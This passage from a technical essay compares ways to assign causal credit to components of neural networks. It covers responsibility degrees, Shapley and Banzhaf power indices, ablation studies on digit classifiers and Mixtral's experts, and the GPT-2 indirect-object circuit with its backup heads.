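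Strobel and colleagues found 10,885 causes in 115 completed runs. Only 52 of these causes consisted of one variable, and 69% of the runs had more than one cause. In a separate test with 28 variables, the average number of causes per prediction ranged from 2,203 to 11,118, depending on how the variables were connected. These problems were synthetic. For a network with 20 variables that flags American food-assistance cases for review, the median was 23 causes per household.

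### Choosing among the sets

The view that only sets are causes correctly implies that removing 80 components would have changed the answer and removing one would not. It does so without supposing that other components behaved differently. An experimenter can also use it to work out how many components to ablate. But it gives no reason to prefer one set of 80 to another, and a list of 10⁵⁷ causes is useless. The list can be shortened to "any 80 of the 200" only because the components are interchangeable.

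Reporting only the smallest causes can be misleading when contributions differ in size. Suppose ten components add ten units each and a hundred others add one each, so the total is again 200 and A still needs 121. The smallest causes are the 45 sets of eight large components. A search that stopped at these sets would miss the hundred small components, which supplied half of A's support.

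## The view that each component is responsible to a degree

Chockler and Halpern count every voter as a cause but give each one a *degree of responsibility*, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as Mr B's surplus support grows. This number reflects both how much support he had to spare, which a list of individual causes omits, and how much each voter mattered, which is missing from a list of sets. For a network, the method gives one number per component instead of an enormous list of sets.

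### Calculating the number

An event that is not a cause under the original Halpern–Pearl definition has responsibility 0. For a cause,

degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

where *k* is the smallest number of other variables we would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. At 6–5, each of Mr B's voters is already decisive, so *k* is 0 and the responsibility is 1. At 11–0, five others must switch to bring the score to 6–5, so each voter has 1/6. At 1001–0, 500 others must switch, and each voter has 1/501. Anyone who voted for the loser has 0.

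In the running example, a component becomes decisive once 79 others drop to a baseline of 0, so its responsibility for A is 1/80. With a baseline of −1, only 39 others need to drop, so its responsibility doubles to 1/40. If A needed only one unit, each component's responsibility would be 1/200 with a baseline of 0, and if A needed all 200, it would be 1.

Backups make the counting less clear. Suzy's throw is decisive if we freeze the fact that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. Chockler and Halpern count only the variables that change, so freezing adds nothing to the count and her responsibility is 1. But they add that it may be unreasonable to imagine Billy, whose aim is perfect, throwing and missing. If we rule that out, we have to stop him throwing to make her throw decisive. That is one change, so her responsibility falls to 1/2. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler,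 Kelly and colleagues, 2024) explains a later formula of Halpern's that counts frozen variables too. This formula also gives 1/2. An attention head with an unused backup could likewise have a responsibility of 1 or 1/2, depending on whether freezing the backup counts.

### Fault tolerance

Engineers can use the same number to judge how many failures a system can survive. Chockler and Halpern's example comes from program verification. Suppose a specification requires some condition to hold at least once while a program runs. If it holds in only one state of the program, that state has responsibility 1. If it holds in three, each has 1/3, and the program still meets the specification if any two of them fail. A designer who wants a robust system should therefore make sure that no part has a high responsibility. Many low values can also be a warning, either that the system has redundant states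 or that the specification is incomplete. (Perhaps the condition was supposed to hold three times.)

For a network, the relevant figure is the highest responsibility of any component. In the running example it is 1/80, so A survives any 79 failures. If A also required a component E to be active, each of the original 200 would still have responsibility 1/80, but E would have responsibility 1, so losing E alone would be enough to lose A.

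### Block votes and partial ablation

The degree of responsibility depends on which values the variables can take. Halpern imagines two voters who both support Mr B, one controlling 8 votes and the other 3. If neither can split their votes, as in most states in the American Electoral College, the larger voter has responsibility 1 and the smaller has 0. The smaller voter is never decisive, whatever the larger one chooses, because Mr B either wins with at least 8 votes or loses with at most 3.

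If voters can split their votes, the voter with 8 votes still has responsibility 1, but the voter with 3 now has 1/2. The larger voter could divide the 8 votes 4–4, and the smaller voter's 3 votes would then decide the result. The split counts as one change because it affects one variable. By the same reasoning, a voter with a single vote would have responsibility 1/2 alongside a voter with 1,000.

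The same thing happens in the earlier network of ten large components, which add ten units each, and a hundred small ones, which add one each. Suppose an experimenter can only switch components off. A large component becomes decisive after seven other large ones are removed, so its responsibility is 1/8. A small one becomes decisive only when the total is exactly 121. Reaching that total means removing seven large components and nine other small ones, so the small component's responsibility is 1/17. If the experimenter can also turn components down partway, eight changes are enough to make the small one decisive. Seven large components are switched off and an eighth is reduced from ten units to one. The small component's responsibility rises to 1/9, close to the large component's 1/8, even though the large one adds ten times as much.

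Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables. A component's responsibility is then its weight divided by the sum of that weight and the smallest total weight of other components that must change. If we use the units as weights, a large component's responsibility is 10/(70 + 10), or 1/8, and a small one's is 1/(79 + 1), or 1/80. These values match the components' sizes much better, and in a network the experimenter can measure the weights instead of inventing them.

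Weighting does not distinguish large contributions from small ones when every contribution is necessary. In Chockler and Halpern's example, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100, and the porch collapses because it can hold only 999. They give each person a responsibility of 1/2 and offer weights as a way to assign more to the first. But the porch would have held if either load had been missing, so by their definition both people have responsibility 1. The weighted formula also gives both of them 1, because removing one load prevents the collapse without any other change.

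### Blame, and uncertainty about a network

To calculate responsibility, we must know what happened and how the system works. Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame* allows for uncertainty by averaging responsibility over the situations someone considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him, but only one rifle holds a live bullet and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman considers all ten equally likely to have it, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

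A component has no beliefs, so in a network any uncertainty has to belong to the researcher. For a single prompt there may be none, because the researcher knows the input and every weight. The natural thing to average over is the range of prompts that the network might receive. Suppose that all 200 components are active on nine prompts out of ten, while on the tenth exactly 121 are active, including the one we are studying. Its average responsibility for A is

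0.9 × 1/80 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.11

About nine tenths of this average comes from the one prompt where losing any supporting component would have changed the answer. A component can therefore have a high average and still play a negligible role in most answers, including the one a researcher wants to explain.

One could also average over baselines. Giving equal weight to 0 and −1 results in 3/160, halfway between 1/80 and 1/40. But this uncertainty differs from that of the marksmen, who could open their rifles and find the live bullet, because no observation of the network would reveal its true baseline.

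### How people assign responsibility

Several experiments have tested whether people's judgments follow the formula. In *Responsibility judgments in voting scenarios*, Gerstenberg, Halpern and Tenenbaum (2015) asked 208 people in the United States to judge 17 votes each, from a set of 170 votes in committees of three or five. Participants saw each member's party, which party supported the policy, how many votes it needed and how everyone voted. They then rated from 0 to 100 how responsible a member was for the outcome. They rated only members whose vote matched the outcome.

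Participants rated members as more responsible the closer they came to being decisive, as the formula predicts, but also when their votes were surprising. In a regression with several factors, ratings rose by about 15 points as the formula's value went from 0 to 1, and fell by about 27 as the share of the committee that voted the same way went from 0 to 1. Voting against one's own party added about 4 points. Participants also held the lone supporter of a policy that needs one vote more responsible than each member of a committee of five that passes a policy needing all five votes, although the formula gives 1 in both cases.

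Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013), in *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, asked 40 people to judge players in a team game. Each player had to click on a moving dot a certain number of times. Some teams needed only one success, others needed everyone to succeed, and others had mixed rules. In one comparison, the rule stayed the same and only the other players' results varied. The average rating for a player was 48 when two changes would have made that player decisive, 58 when one change would have, and 82 or 90 when the player was already decisive. The formula gives 1/3, 1/2 and 1 for these cases, which matches the order of the ratings, but the ratings fell less steeply.

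Other comparisons contradicted the formula. When all four members of a team failed and one success would have been enough, each player was decisive and had responsibility 1. When the team needed four successes, each player had responsibility 1/4, yet participants blamed a player more. Lagnado and colleagues explain the higher blame by how important a player was before the game began. Suppose a team has two players, each with an even chance of success. If one success is enough, one player's failure cuts the team's chance of winning from 100% to 50%. If both must succeed, it cuts the chance to zero. Combining this importance with the formula raised the correlation with participants' ratings from 0.77 to 0.90.

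Prior importance also affects how people judge the parts of a machine, which have no duties to a team. In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, Lagnado and Gerstenberg replaced the players in the team game with parts of an abstract machine and asked 38 people to what extent a part had caused the machine to pass or fail a test. The answers had a correlation of 0.95 with those for the team game, and on average people gave prior importance slightly more weight for machines than for teams. Individuals differed greatly, with some considering only prior importance and others only how close a part was to being decisive.

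These studies are about ordinary judgment in groups of at most five, so they cannot establish which measure is right for a network. They do suggest that a reader who learns that a component was highly responsible for an answer may infer that the network usually needs that component, which the formula does not imply.

### Estimating responsibility in image classifiers

Chockler, Kelly and colleagues built ReX, a tool that estimates how responsible each part of an image is for a classifier's label. ReX treats the classifier as a black box. Each pixel is a variable that is either visible or masked, and the outcome is whether the classifier still gives its original label. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that is enough to produce that label when all the others are masked.

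ReX instead uses *sufficient responsibility*, which is one divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the pixel. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) applies this to larger regions, so if the smallest sufficient set has five parts, each pixel in them has a value of 1/5. In the running example, sufficient responsibility would be 1/121, not 1/80. Redundancy raises sufficient responsibility and lowers ordinary responsibility. If A needed only one unit, each component would have a sufficient responsibility of 1 and an ordinary responsibility of 1/200. If A needed all 200, these values would be reversed.

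Chockler and colleagues prove that their measure agrees with Halpern's later formula, but only when we apply that formula to a fully masked image and ask what caused the *loss* of the label. So a high value for a region on a ReX map does not mean that the original image's label depended on that region.

Finding exact explanations is intractable, so ReX approximates them:

1. It divides the image at random into four rectangles, masks them in every combination and runs the classifier on each result.
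2. It scores the rectangles, then divides the important ones into four again. If two rectangles are needed together, it leaves one visible while dividing the other.
3. It stops when the pieces are smaller than ten pixels or all four have the same score.
4. It repeats the process from 20 random starting divisions, by default, and averages the scores.
5. It adds pixels in order of score until the classifier gives the original label.

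On four image collections, the resulting explanations covered on average about 3–4% of the image for ResNet50 and ConvNeXt, and 14–22% for a vision transformer. One photograph of a starfish had four separate peaks of responsibility, and the pixels around any one of them were enough to produce the label. The input therefore overdetermined the label, regardless of what happened inside the network.

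The averaging also changes what ReX measures. According to *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026), which uses ReX, responsibility tends to concentrate on pixels that appear in many of the combinations that preserve the label, whereas the exact definition considers only the smallest combination. Masking also has the usual baseline problem, as Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) acknowledge in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, because virtually every masked image ReX creates is unlike the images the classifier normally handles.

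Applying the method to internal components would raise two further difficulties. Chockler and colleagues reasonably assume that pixels are causally independent, since covering one does not change another. That assumption is false for components in different layers, because removing an early one can alter later ones or activate a backup. An experimenter would have to decide which later components to freeze, and the search would be much larger.

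ReX also relies on important pixels being close together, so that a rectangle containing them stands out. Components have no comparable layout. If we divide the 200 components into four groups of 50, any three groups are enough for A, but two are not. All four groups get the same score, so the method stops dividing them. Another division into equal groups gives the same result. Every component therefore ends up with the same score, and the final step picks an arbitrary 121 of them. The method should be more informative when a few components contribute most of the effect.

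### Routes and shares

Responsibility depends only on the fewest changes that would make a component decisive, not on how many ways there are to do so. Lagnado and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a team succeeded only if two essential players both succeeded and at least one of two interchangeable players did. All four failed. Two changes were needed to make each player decisive, so the formula gives each a responsibility of 1/3. But there were two ways to make an essential player decisive, because the other essential player could succeed along with either interchangeable one, and only one way to make an interchangeable player decisive. Participants blamed the essential players more than the interchangeable ones.

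Halpern suggests that responsibility could depend on the number of routes. When the voter with 8 votes can split them, three of the eight possible changes (to 5–3, 4–4 or 3–5) make the voter with 3 votes decisive, so the smaller voter would have 3/8 instead of 1/2. In the running example, counting the shortest routes would not change the ranking, because every component has the same number, about 6.6 × 10⁵⁶. Halpern also considers a steeper formula, 1/2ᵏ, under which each component's responsibility would be about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁴. Because the values depend on the formula, the order of components is more meaningful than the size of the numbers.

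The numbers also aren't shares of a whole, since they add up to 11/6 at 11–0, to 6 at 6–5 and to 2.5 in the running example. Lagnado and colleagues don't consider this a fault, because several people can each be fully responsible for one outcome, and courts do not shorten a murderer's sentence because there were accomplices. Chockler and Halpern note a principle of American tort law that a defendant's responsibility does not shrink because another wrongdoer also caused the injury. That principle counts against giving the eleven voters 1/6 each. But the numbers can't be used to work out how much of an answer came from attention heads and how much from MLPs, because that requires shares that add up to the whole.

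The formula also assigns the same responsibility, 1, to the only voter in an election won 1–0 and to each of the hundred voters on the winning side of an election won 100–99. Chockler and Halpern admit that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They mention work on an alternative based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who produced it.

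In *Degrees of Causation* (2009), the philosophers Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees start from the NESS test instead. One way to turn that test into a measure is to count the sufficient sets in which each component is necessary, then divide by the total count for all components. The results add up to one, and each component in the running example gets 1/200. Each would get the same share if A needed only one unit or all 200. Because identical components always split the total equally, their shares don't show how much support the answer had to spare.

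## The view that credit should be shared by voting-power indices

Since the 1950s, game theorists have divided credit for joint results into shares that add up to the whole. These shares can measure power in councils and parliaments, where a member's influence can differ greatly from their number of votes. The Wolfram Demonstrations Project's *Power in Weighted Voting Systems* gives the example of a council whose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes and need 51 to pass a measure. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with 1, because either can pass a measure with the largest member, but the two together fall one vote short.

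Researchers apply this idea to a network by treating its components as voters and its answer as the result of their vote. A component's credit is its power to change that result, averaged over many groups of components that might have been active.

### Two ways to measure power

To calculate the *Shapley–Shubik index*, let the members join in a random order and add up their votes. The member whose votes bring the total up to the quota is *pivotal*, and each member's index is the fraction of orders in which that member is pivotal. The council has six possible orders:

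- 50, 49, 1: the member with 49 votes is pivotal.
- 50, 1, 49: the member with 1 vote is pivotal.
- The other four orders: the member with 50 votes is pivotal.

The indices are therefore 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6.

The *Banzhaf index* does not depend on order. For each winning coalition, we count the critical members, those whose departure would make it lose. Both members are critical in the coalition of 50 and 49 and in the coalition of 50 and 1. When all three vote together, only the member with 50 votes is critical. The counts are 3, 1 and 1, so the normalised indices are 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Dividing each count instead by 4, the number of coalitions that the other two members could form, gives unnormalised values of 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4. Each is the probability that a member would be decisive if the other two voted by tossing coins.

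Both methods extend to results that come in degrees. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, set out the general formulas. Let *v*(*S*) be the result that a coalition *S* achieves, with *v* = 0 for the empty coalition, and let *n* be the number of players. The *marginal contribution* of player *i* to a coalition is *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*). Summing over every coalition *S* that does not contain *i*,

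Shapley value = Σ [|*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × marginal contribution to *S*

Banzhaf value = Σ [1 / 2ⁿ⁻¹] × marginal contribution to *S*

The Shapley weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. If *v* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the first formula gives the Shapley–Shubik index.

Part of the Shapley value's appeal is that it is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

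- *Efficiency*: the shares add up to the result of the whole group.
- *Symmetry*: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- *Null player*: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- *Additivity*: a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of their shares in each.

The Banzhaf value lacks only efficiency, the requirement that the values add up to the total being shared. In the council, the unnormalised values add up to 5/4 instead of 1. Normalising them makes them add up to 1, but additivity then fails.

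Naudot and colleagues also consider a principle they call counterfactuality, which gives a player positive credit only if removing that player from the full group would make the result worse. Neither value satisfies it in general. This is an advantage in cases of overdetermination, because a rule that satisfied it would give every voter in an 11–0 win a score of zero.

### The 200 components

In the running example, let *v* be 1 if the network answers A with the components in *S* active and the rest at a baseline of 0. In any order, the 121st component to join is pivotal, so each component has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/200. A component's Banzhaf value is the probability that exactly 120 of the other 199 are active when each is on or off by a coin toss:

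199! / (120! × 79! × 2¹⁹⁹) ≈ 0.0008

The degree of responsibility, which was 1/80, starts instead from the network's actual state. The Shapley–Shubik index starts with no components, adds them one at a time, and gives every coalition size the same weight. The Banzhaf value gives every *coalition* the same weight, and most coalitions contain about half the components. Since A needs 121 components, a random coalition is rarely exactly one short.

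The three measures also react differently when the number of units that A needs changes:

| Units needed | Responsibility | Shapley–Shubik index | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/200 | 1/200 | about 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| 80 | 1/121 | 1/200 | 0.0008 |
| 121 | 1/80 | 1/200 | 0.0008 |
| 200 | 1 | 1/200 | about 10⁻⁶⁰ |

Only responsibility depends on how much support A had to spare. The Banzhaf value is the same whether A has 120 components to spare or 79, and needing one component gives the same value as needing all of them. The Banzhaf value is also very sensitive to the baseline. With a baseline of −1, A needs 161 active components, and the Banzhaf value falls to about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, while the Shapley–Shubik index remains 1/200.

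These differences disappear if *v* is the total S instead of the answer. Every component then adds one unit to every coalition, so its Shapley value, its Banzhaf value and the effect of ablating it alone are all 1. Power indices can therefore provide more information than single ablations only when a component's effect depends on which others are present.

### From lesions to networks

Neuroscientists took up these methods because damaging one part of a nervous system at a time can be misleading. *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis* (Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues, 2003) concluded that experiments must damage several parts at once, even in simple neuronal systems. *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks* (Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues, 2004) proposed using the Shapley value to analyse such experiments.

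Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005), in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, applied the method to worms that find food by following chemicals. They treated eight pairs of sensory neurons as players. The value of a coalition was how well a worm found the chemical with only those pairs intact. The available data covered only 31 of the 256 coalitions, so they predicted the rest with a statistical model. One pair, ASE, contributed most for all four chemicals tested. Another pair, ASH, had a negative contribution, meaning that on average the worms did better without it.

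Artificial networks are easier to study in this way because an experimenter can damage and restore them at will. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, used a small network that plays Space Invaders. Neuron 0 had the highest Shapley value, but removing it alone barely changed the network's score, so an experimenter who removed only single neurons would have dismissed it. Its importance came mostly from a connection to itself. Cutting that connection did more damage than cutting any other, although removing the whole neuron, along with all 11 of its connections, did no harm. Presumably the neuron sends harmful signals when it has lost only the connection to itself.

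The procedure for a network has five steps:

1. Choose the players, such as neurons, attention heads or experts.
2. Choose the value of a coalition, such as accuracy on a set of test questions or the margin on one prompt.
3. Choose a baseline for the components outside the coalition.
4. Put the components in a random order and remove them one at a time, recording how much the value changes with each removal. Repeat with new orders and average the changes for each component.
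5. Stop when the averages are precise enough.

This method takes a lot of computation because the network must be run repeatedly. One ordering of 256 components requires 256 evaluations, so a thousand orderings require 256,000, and each evaluation may involve many test questions.

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, made the method practical for much larger networks. They studied Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, which detect patterns in images. They used the network's accuracy as the value of a coalition and each filter's average output as its baseline. They saved time by stopping each sequence of removals once the network became useless, and by spending most of their samples on filters that might be among the 100 most important.

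Removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference, so accuracy depended heavily on a few filters. The top filters mattered less in a second network when Ghorbani and Zou trained it with dropout, which switches filters off at random. They also used Shapley values to repair a network that guesses gender from photographs of faces. Switching off the filters with the most negative effect on accuracy across groups raised accuracy on black women's faces from 54.7% to 81.9%.

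### Banzhaf values for neurons

In *Using Cooperative Game Theory to Prune Neural Networks* (2023), Diaz-Ortiz, Kempinski and colleagues compared the Shapley and Banzhaf values as ways to choose which neurons to keep when shrinking a network. They also used a *biased* Banzhaf value, in which each other neuron joins the coalition with probability *d* instead of 1/2. To choose *d*, they removed random neurons until the network's output became as uncertain as possible. For LeNet5, a small network that reads handwritten digits, this happened when about 22.5% of the neurons remained.

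When Diaz-Ortiz and colleagues ranked the neurons once and kept the best, the ordinary Banzhaf value did poorly and the biased one did best. They suggest that coalitions of about half the neurons reveal little about which neurons matter for accuracy. But when they removed neurons gradually and recalculated the values after each step, the biased version did worse than both the ordinary Banzhaf value and the Shapley value. The most informative coalitions therefore depended on what the ranking was for. On AlexNet, a larger image network, their method did slightly worse than removing the smallest weights, perhaps because the estimated values were too inaccurate.

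### Digit classifiers and Mixtral's experts

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the lesion-based Shapley method to small networks and a large language model. The small networks had 200 hidden neurons and classified handwritten digits. The team trained some without *regularisation*, which penalises large weights, and others with either an L1 penalty (on the absolute size of the weights) or an L2 penalty (on their squares). They trained ten networks of each type, and all were more than 90% accurate.

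They calculated each neuron's Shapley value with a baseline of zero, then removed the 40 neurons with the highest values. The regularised networks' accuracy fell to chance (the effect was stronger under L1), while the unregularised networks still got about half the digits right. When they removed the other 160 neurons instead, the regularised networks were just as accurate as before and the unregularised ones slightly less accurate.

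Dixit and colleagues measured how widely contributions were spread across a network's neurons. They squared each neuron's Shapley value, converted the squares to proportions, and divided the entropy of those proportions by its maximum. The result is 1 if all neurons contribute equally and close to 0 if one neuron dominates, so our 200 components would score 1. The unregularised networks scored higher than the regularised ones at every size, though all the scores fell as the networks grew. Contributions were spread most widely for the digit 9 and least widely for the digit 1. In unregularised networks of up to about 50 neurons, the size of a neuron's weights had almost no correlation with its Shapley value.

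The language model was Mixtral 8x7B, which has eight experts in each of 32 layers, or 256 in total, and uses two per layer for each token. Dixit and colleagues measured how much each expert contributed to arithmetic, to identifying languages and to naming capital cities. They sampled 1,000 orderings, which took just under nine days on one graphics processor. Average accuracy was 87.8%, and removing one expert in an early layer cut it by 16%, but removing the other seven experts in that layer made little difference.

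They then removed experts according to the arithmetic rankings and tested the model on GSM8K, a set of math word problems on which it normally scored about 65%. Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy. Removing the five lowest reduced it by 4% on average, and removing the 70 lowest reduced it by only 14%. Removing a single high-ranked expert lowered accuracy about as much as removing those 70, and removing the top 40 reduced it to zero.

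Many experts were therefore dispensable, even though the model depended heavily on a few. The rankings also predicted performance on a harder task than the one used to calculate them. But they are based on accuracy over many problems, so they do not establish whether any given expert, high-ranked or low-ranked, contributed to a particular answer.

### Attention heads

*Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) uses estimated Shapley values to choose which attention heads to switch off while a model completes computer code. Most heads had values close to zero, so the experiments often switched off fewer heads than their limit allowed.

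Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, approximates a Shapley value for each attention head. He recorded which tokens received the most attention from each head in each of 500 mathematical problems. A head's score was the entropy of these patterns (how much they varied) plus half its total overlap with the other heads in its layer. In GPT-2, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads raised *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38. When he removed 12% of heads or fewer, random choices sometimes did better.

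The scores are hard to interpret as causal power, because Bouchaffra calculated them without ablating anything. His formulas are also inconsistent. Overlap between two heads should lower their scores under his general definition, but it raises them in the formula he used, so a head that duplicates others could look more important. In the first layer of BERT, another language model, almost every pair of heads had an overlap of 6.215, which he takes as evidence of redundancy. That number is the natural logarithm of 500, the highest value that 500 examples can give. It would appear whenever every example produced a unique pattern in each head, so it may reflect the small sample more than any similarity between the heads.

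### Power and what actually happened

A committee member's power does not depend on how anyone votes. In a committee of eleven, each member has a Shapley–Shubik index of 1/11, whether they vote for the winner or the loser. Power is a capacity to affect outcomes across many possible situations, but an actual cause must have contributed to one particular event.

Defenders can reply by defining the game on a single input. For a particular ballot, being present means voting as one actually did, and being absent means voting for Mr G. When Mr B wins 6–5, each of his six voters has a share of 1/6, and the other five have none because they vote for Mr G whether present or absent. At 11–0, all eleven have 1/11. Researchers can do the same with networks. Shapley values are additive, so a neuron's value for accuracy is already the average of its values on individual inputs, and researchers only have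 to report those separately. Dixit and colleagues do something similar for a network that generates faces, calculating how much each filter contributes to every pixel of a particular image.

Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, define a small game inside each attention head. The players are the head's query (what it searches for), its key (what each earlier position is matched on) and its value (the information it copies). Each can come from the prompt of interest or from a contrasting prompt. Three players form only eight coalitions, which is few enough to calculate the Shapley values exactly. When the model had to complete a sentence with the right name, the heads that copied the name depended most on their queries, while the heads that directed information to other heads depended most on their keys. The baseline comes from a real prompt, but most coalitions mix two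 prompts, which never happens in normal use.

Even on a single input, the indices can credit a backup that did nothing. If either Suzy's rock or Billy's is enough to break the bottle, each child gets 1/2, although only Suzy's rock hit it. *Multi-Resolution Attribution from Adaptive Routing State* (2026) describes a similar result for a system that sends each of 880 programming problems to one of several language models. All the models that could have solved a problem get equal Shapley values, including those the system did not use. We can avoid this by holding the backup's actual behaviour fixed in every coalition, as in Halpern's modified definition. If Billy's rock misses in every coalition, Suzy gets all the credit. But the experimenter then needs to know which components are backups before calculating the values.

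### Coalitions that never occur

Most of the coalitions used to compute a power index put a network in states it never enters. For the Shapley value, half of the sampled coalitions contain fewer than half of the components. Ghorbani and Zou could skip many small coalitions because the network no longer worked with so few components. Even when a damaged network still produces answers, its behaviour may reflect the damage more than its normal workings.

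When an answer has a lot of support to spare, a component can tip it only when most of the surplus is gone. Whichever coalitions we choose, components therefore have power only in situations very unlike the one that occurred. We can make the biased Banzhaf value favor coalitions close to the network's actual state by choosing a high *d*, but the components then have almost no power. In the running example, if each of the other components is active with probability 0.9, the chance that any given component is decisive is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. If the probability is 0.6, the chance is about 0.06, but the network is then missing about 40% of its components. The Shapley value averages these chances over every probability from 0 to 1 and so arrives at 1/200.

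Using the margin as the value reduces the problem. The choice of coalitions then makes no difference in a purely additive network, but it still matters in a real one. The shares also explain only the size of the margin, not why it was enough.

### Adding up shares

Although the shares add up to one, they don't give a single answer to how much credit each part of a network deserves, because the answer depends on how we group the components. Suppose 60 of our components are attention heads and 140 are MLP neurons. Adding up their individual shares gives the heads 30% of the credit and the neurons 70%. But if we treat all the heads as one player and all the neurons as another, the neurons get 100% and the heads get nothing, because the neurons are enough for A by themselves and the heads are not. Naudot and colleagues warn that changing the grouping changes the game, so scores from different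 groupings are not comparable.

The shares also do not predict the effect of removing a group of components. Removing any 79 components, which together hold 39.5% of the credit, leaves the answer unchanged, but removing an 80th changes it.

### Interactions and coalition sizes

Dixit and colleagues acknowledge that individual contributions cannot reveal whether two neurons are redundant. If either of two neurons is enough for an answer, each has a Shapley value of 1/2, and the same is true if both are necessary. An *interaction index* separates these cases by comparing what two components add together with what they add separately:

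interaction = *v*(both) − *v*(first alone) − *v*(second alone) + *v*(neither)

This difference is −1 if either neuron alone is enough and +1 if both are necessary. In a larger network, researchers average it over coalitions of the other components. Kaufman and colleagues found a negative interaction between the ASE and ASH pairs of neurons for three of the four chemicals, meaning that each pair contributed less when the other was intact. Fakhar and Hilgetag found a few pairs of components in their game-playing network where a second lesion restored performance lost to the first.

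Interaction indices work much less well when redundancy is spread over many components. For any two of our 200 components, the interaction is +1 if exactly 119 others are active, because both are then needed to reach 121. It is −1 if exactly 120 others are active, because either one is then enough, and zero otherwise. If we give each coalition size equal weight, as the Shapley value does, these cases cancel exactly, and the index shows no redundancy even though A has 79 components to spare. With Banzhaf weights, the average is slightly positive because there are more coalitions of 119 than of 120, so the components look as though they need each other.

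Naudot and colleagues describe another kind of index that gives credit to coalition sizes instead of individual players. It measures how much the average result changes when a coalition grows by one member. In the running example, this is 1 when the coalition grows from 120 to 121 members and 0 at every other size. Since 200 components were active, this means A would survive the loss of any 79. The index does not identify which components matter, but here they are all alike. If their contributions differed in size, the change would be spread over a range of coalition sizes, because a few large components can contribute as much as many small ones.

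## The view that a small circuit is the explanation

Responsibility scores and power indices give every component a number, which makes a long list. Many interpretability researchers want a shorter explanation, so they look for a small part of the network that produces the behaviour and try to work out what each piece does. If we draw a network's computation as a graph, with components as nodes and connections as edges, a *circuit* is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, describe this work as based on the hypothesis that language models implement their abilities through small subnetworks.

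If the hypothesis is right, most of a network is irrelevant to any one behaviour, and the 200 equal components of the running example are a poor model of real networks. A circuit can also explain *how* the network reaches an answer, which a list of interchangeable contributors cannot do, because the circuit's parts have different functions.

### Indirect object identification

The most studied circuit comes from GPT-2 small, a tiny model by today's standards. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) examines how the model completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one name. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the sentence stops after "John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. GPT-2 small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by an average margin of 3.56.

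One way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found attention heads that correspond to these steps:

- *Duplicate token heads* detect that "John" has appeared before.
- *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for the subject, John) use this signal to steer later heads away from John.
- *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

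Previous token heads and induction heads provide a second signal that John is a repeat. Negative name movers lower the score of the right name, and backup name movers copy it when the ordinary name movers are missing. In total, the circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's activity, only along chosen connections, with its activity on a prompt containing three unrelated names, and measured the change in the margin. They found three heads that directly raised the score of the right name, then repeated the procedure to find which heads influenced those three, and so on towards the input.

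On this account, the model relies on detecting repeated names, so repeating Mary's name should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these prompts without the circuit, but the account does more than list the heads that matter, because it also yields a prediction about the model's errors.

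### Backup heads

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the margin fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers selected the eight heads with the largest effects after the removal and called them backups. Before the removal, four of these heads had behaved much like name movers. The other four had not, and one of those four had been copying John's name.

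In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups take over when the name movers are removed. On their prompts, the removal cut the margin from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Because the backups were already contributing a little before the removal, the case is a mixture of preemption and ordinary addition. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

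Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while holding the backups at their original activity, the kind of freezing Halpern's modified definition allows. The margin fell by a further 0.57. By this measure, the name movers contributed about 0.85 to the margin, three times the estimate from plain ablation.

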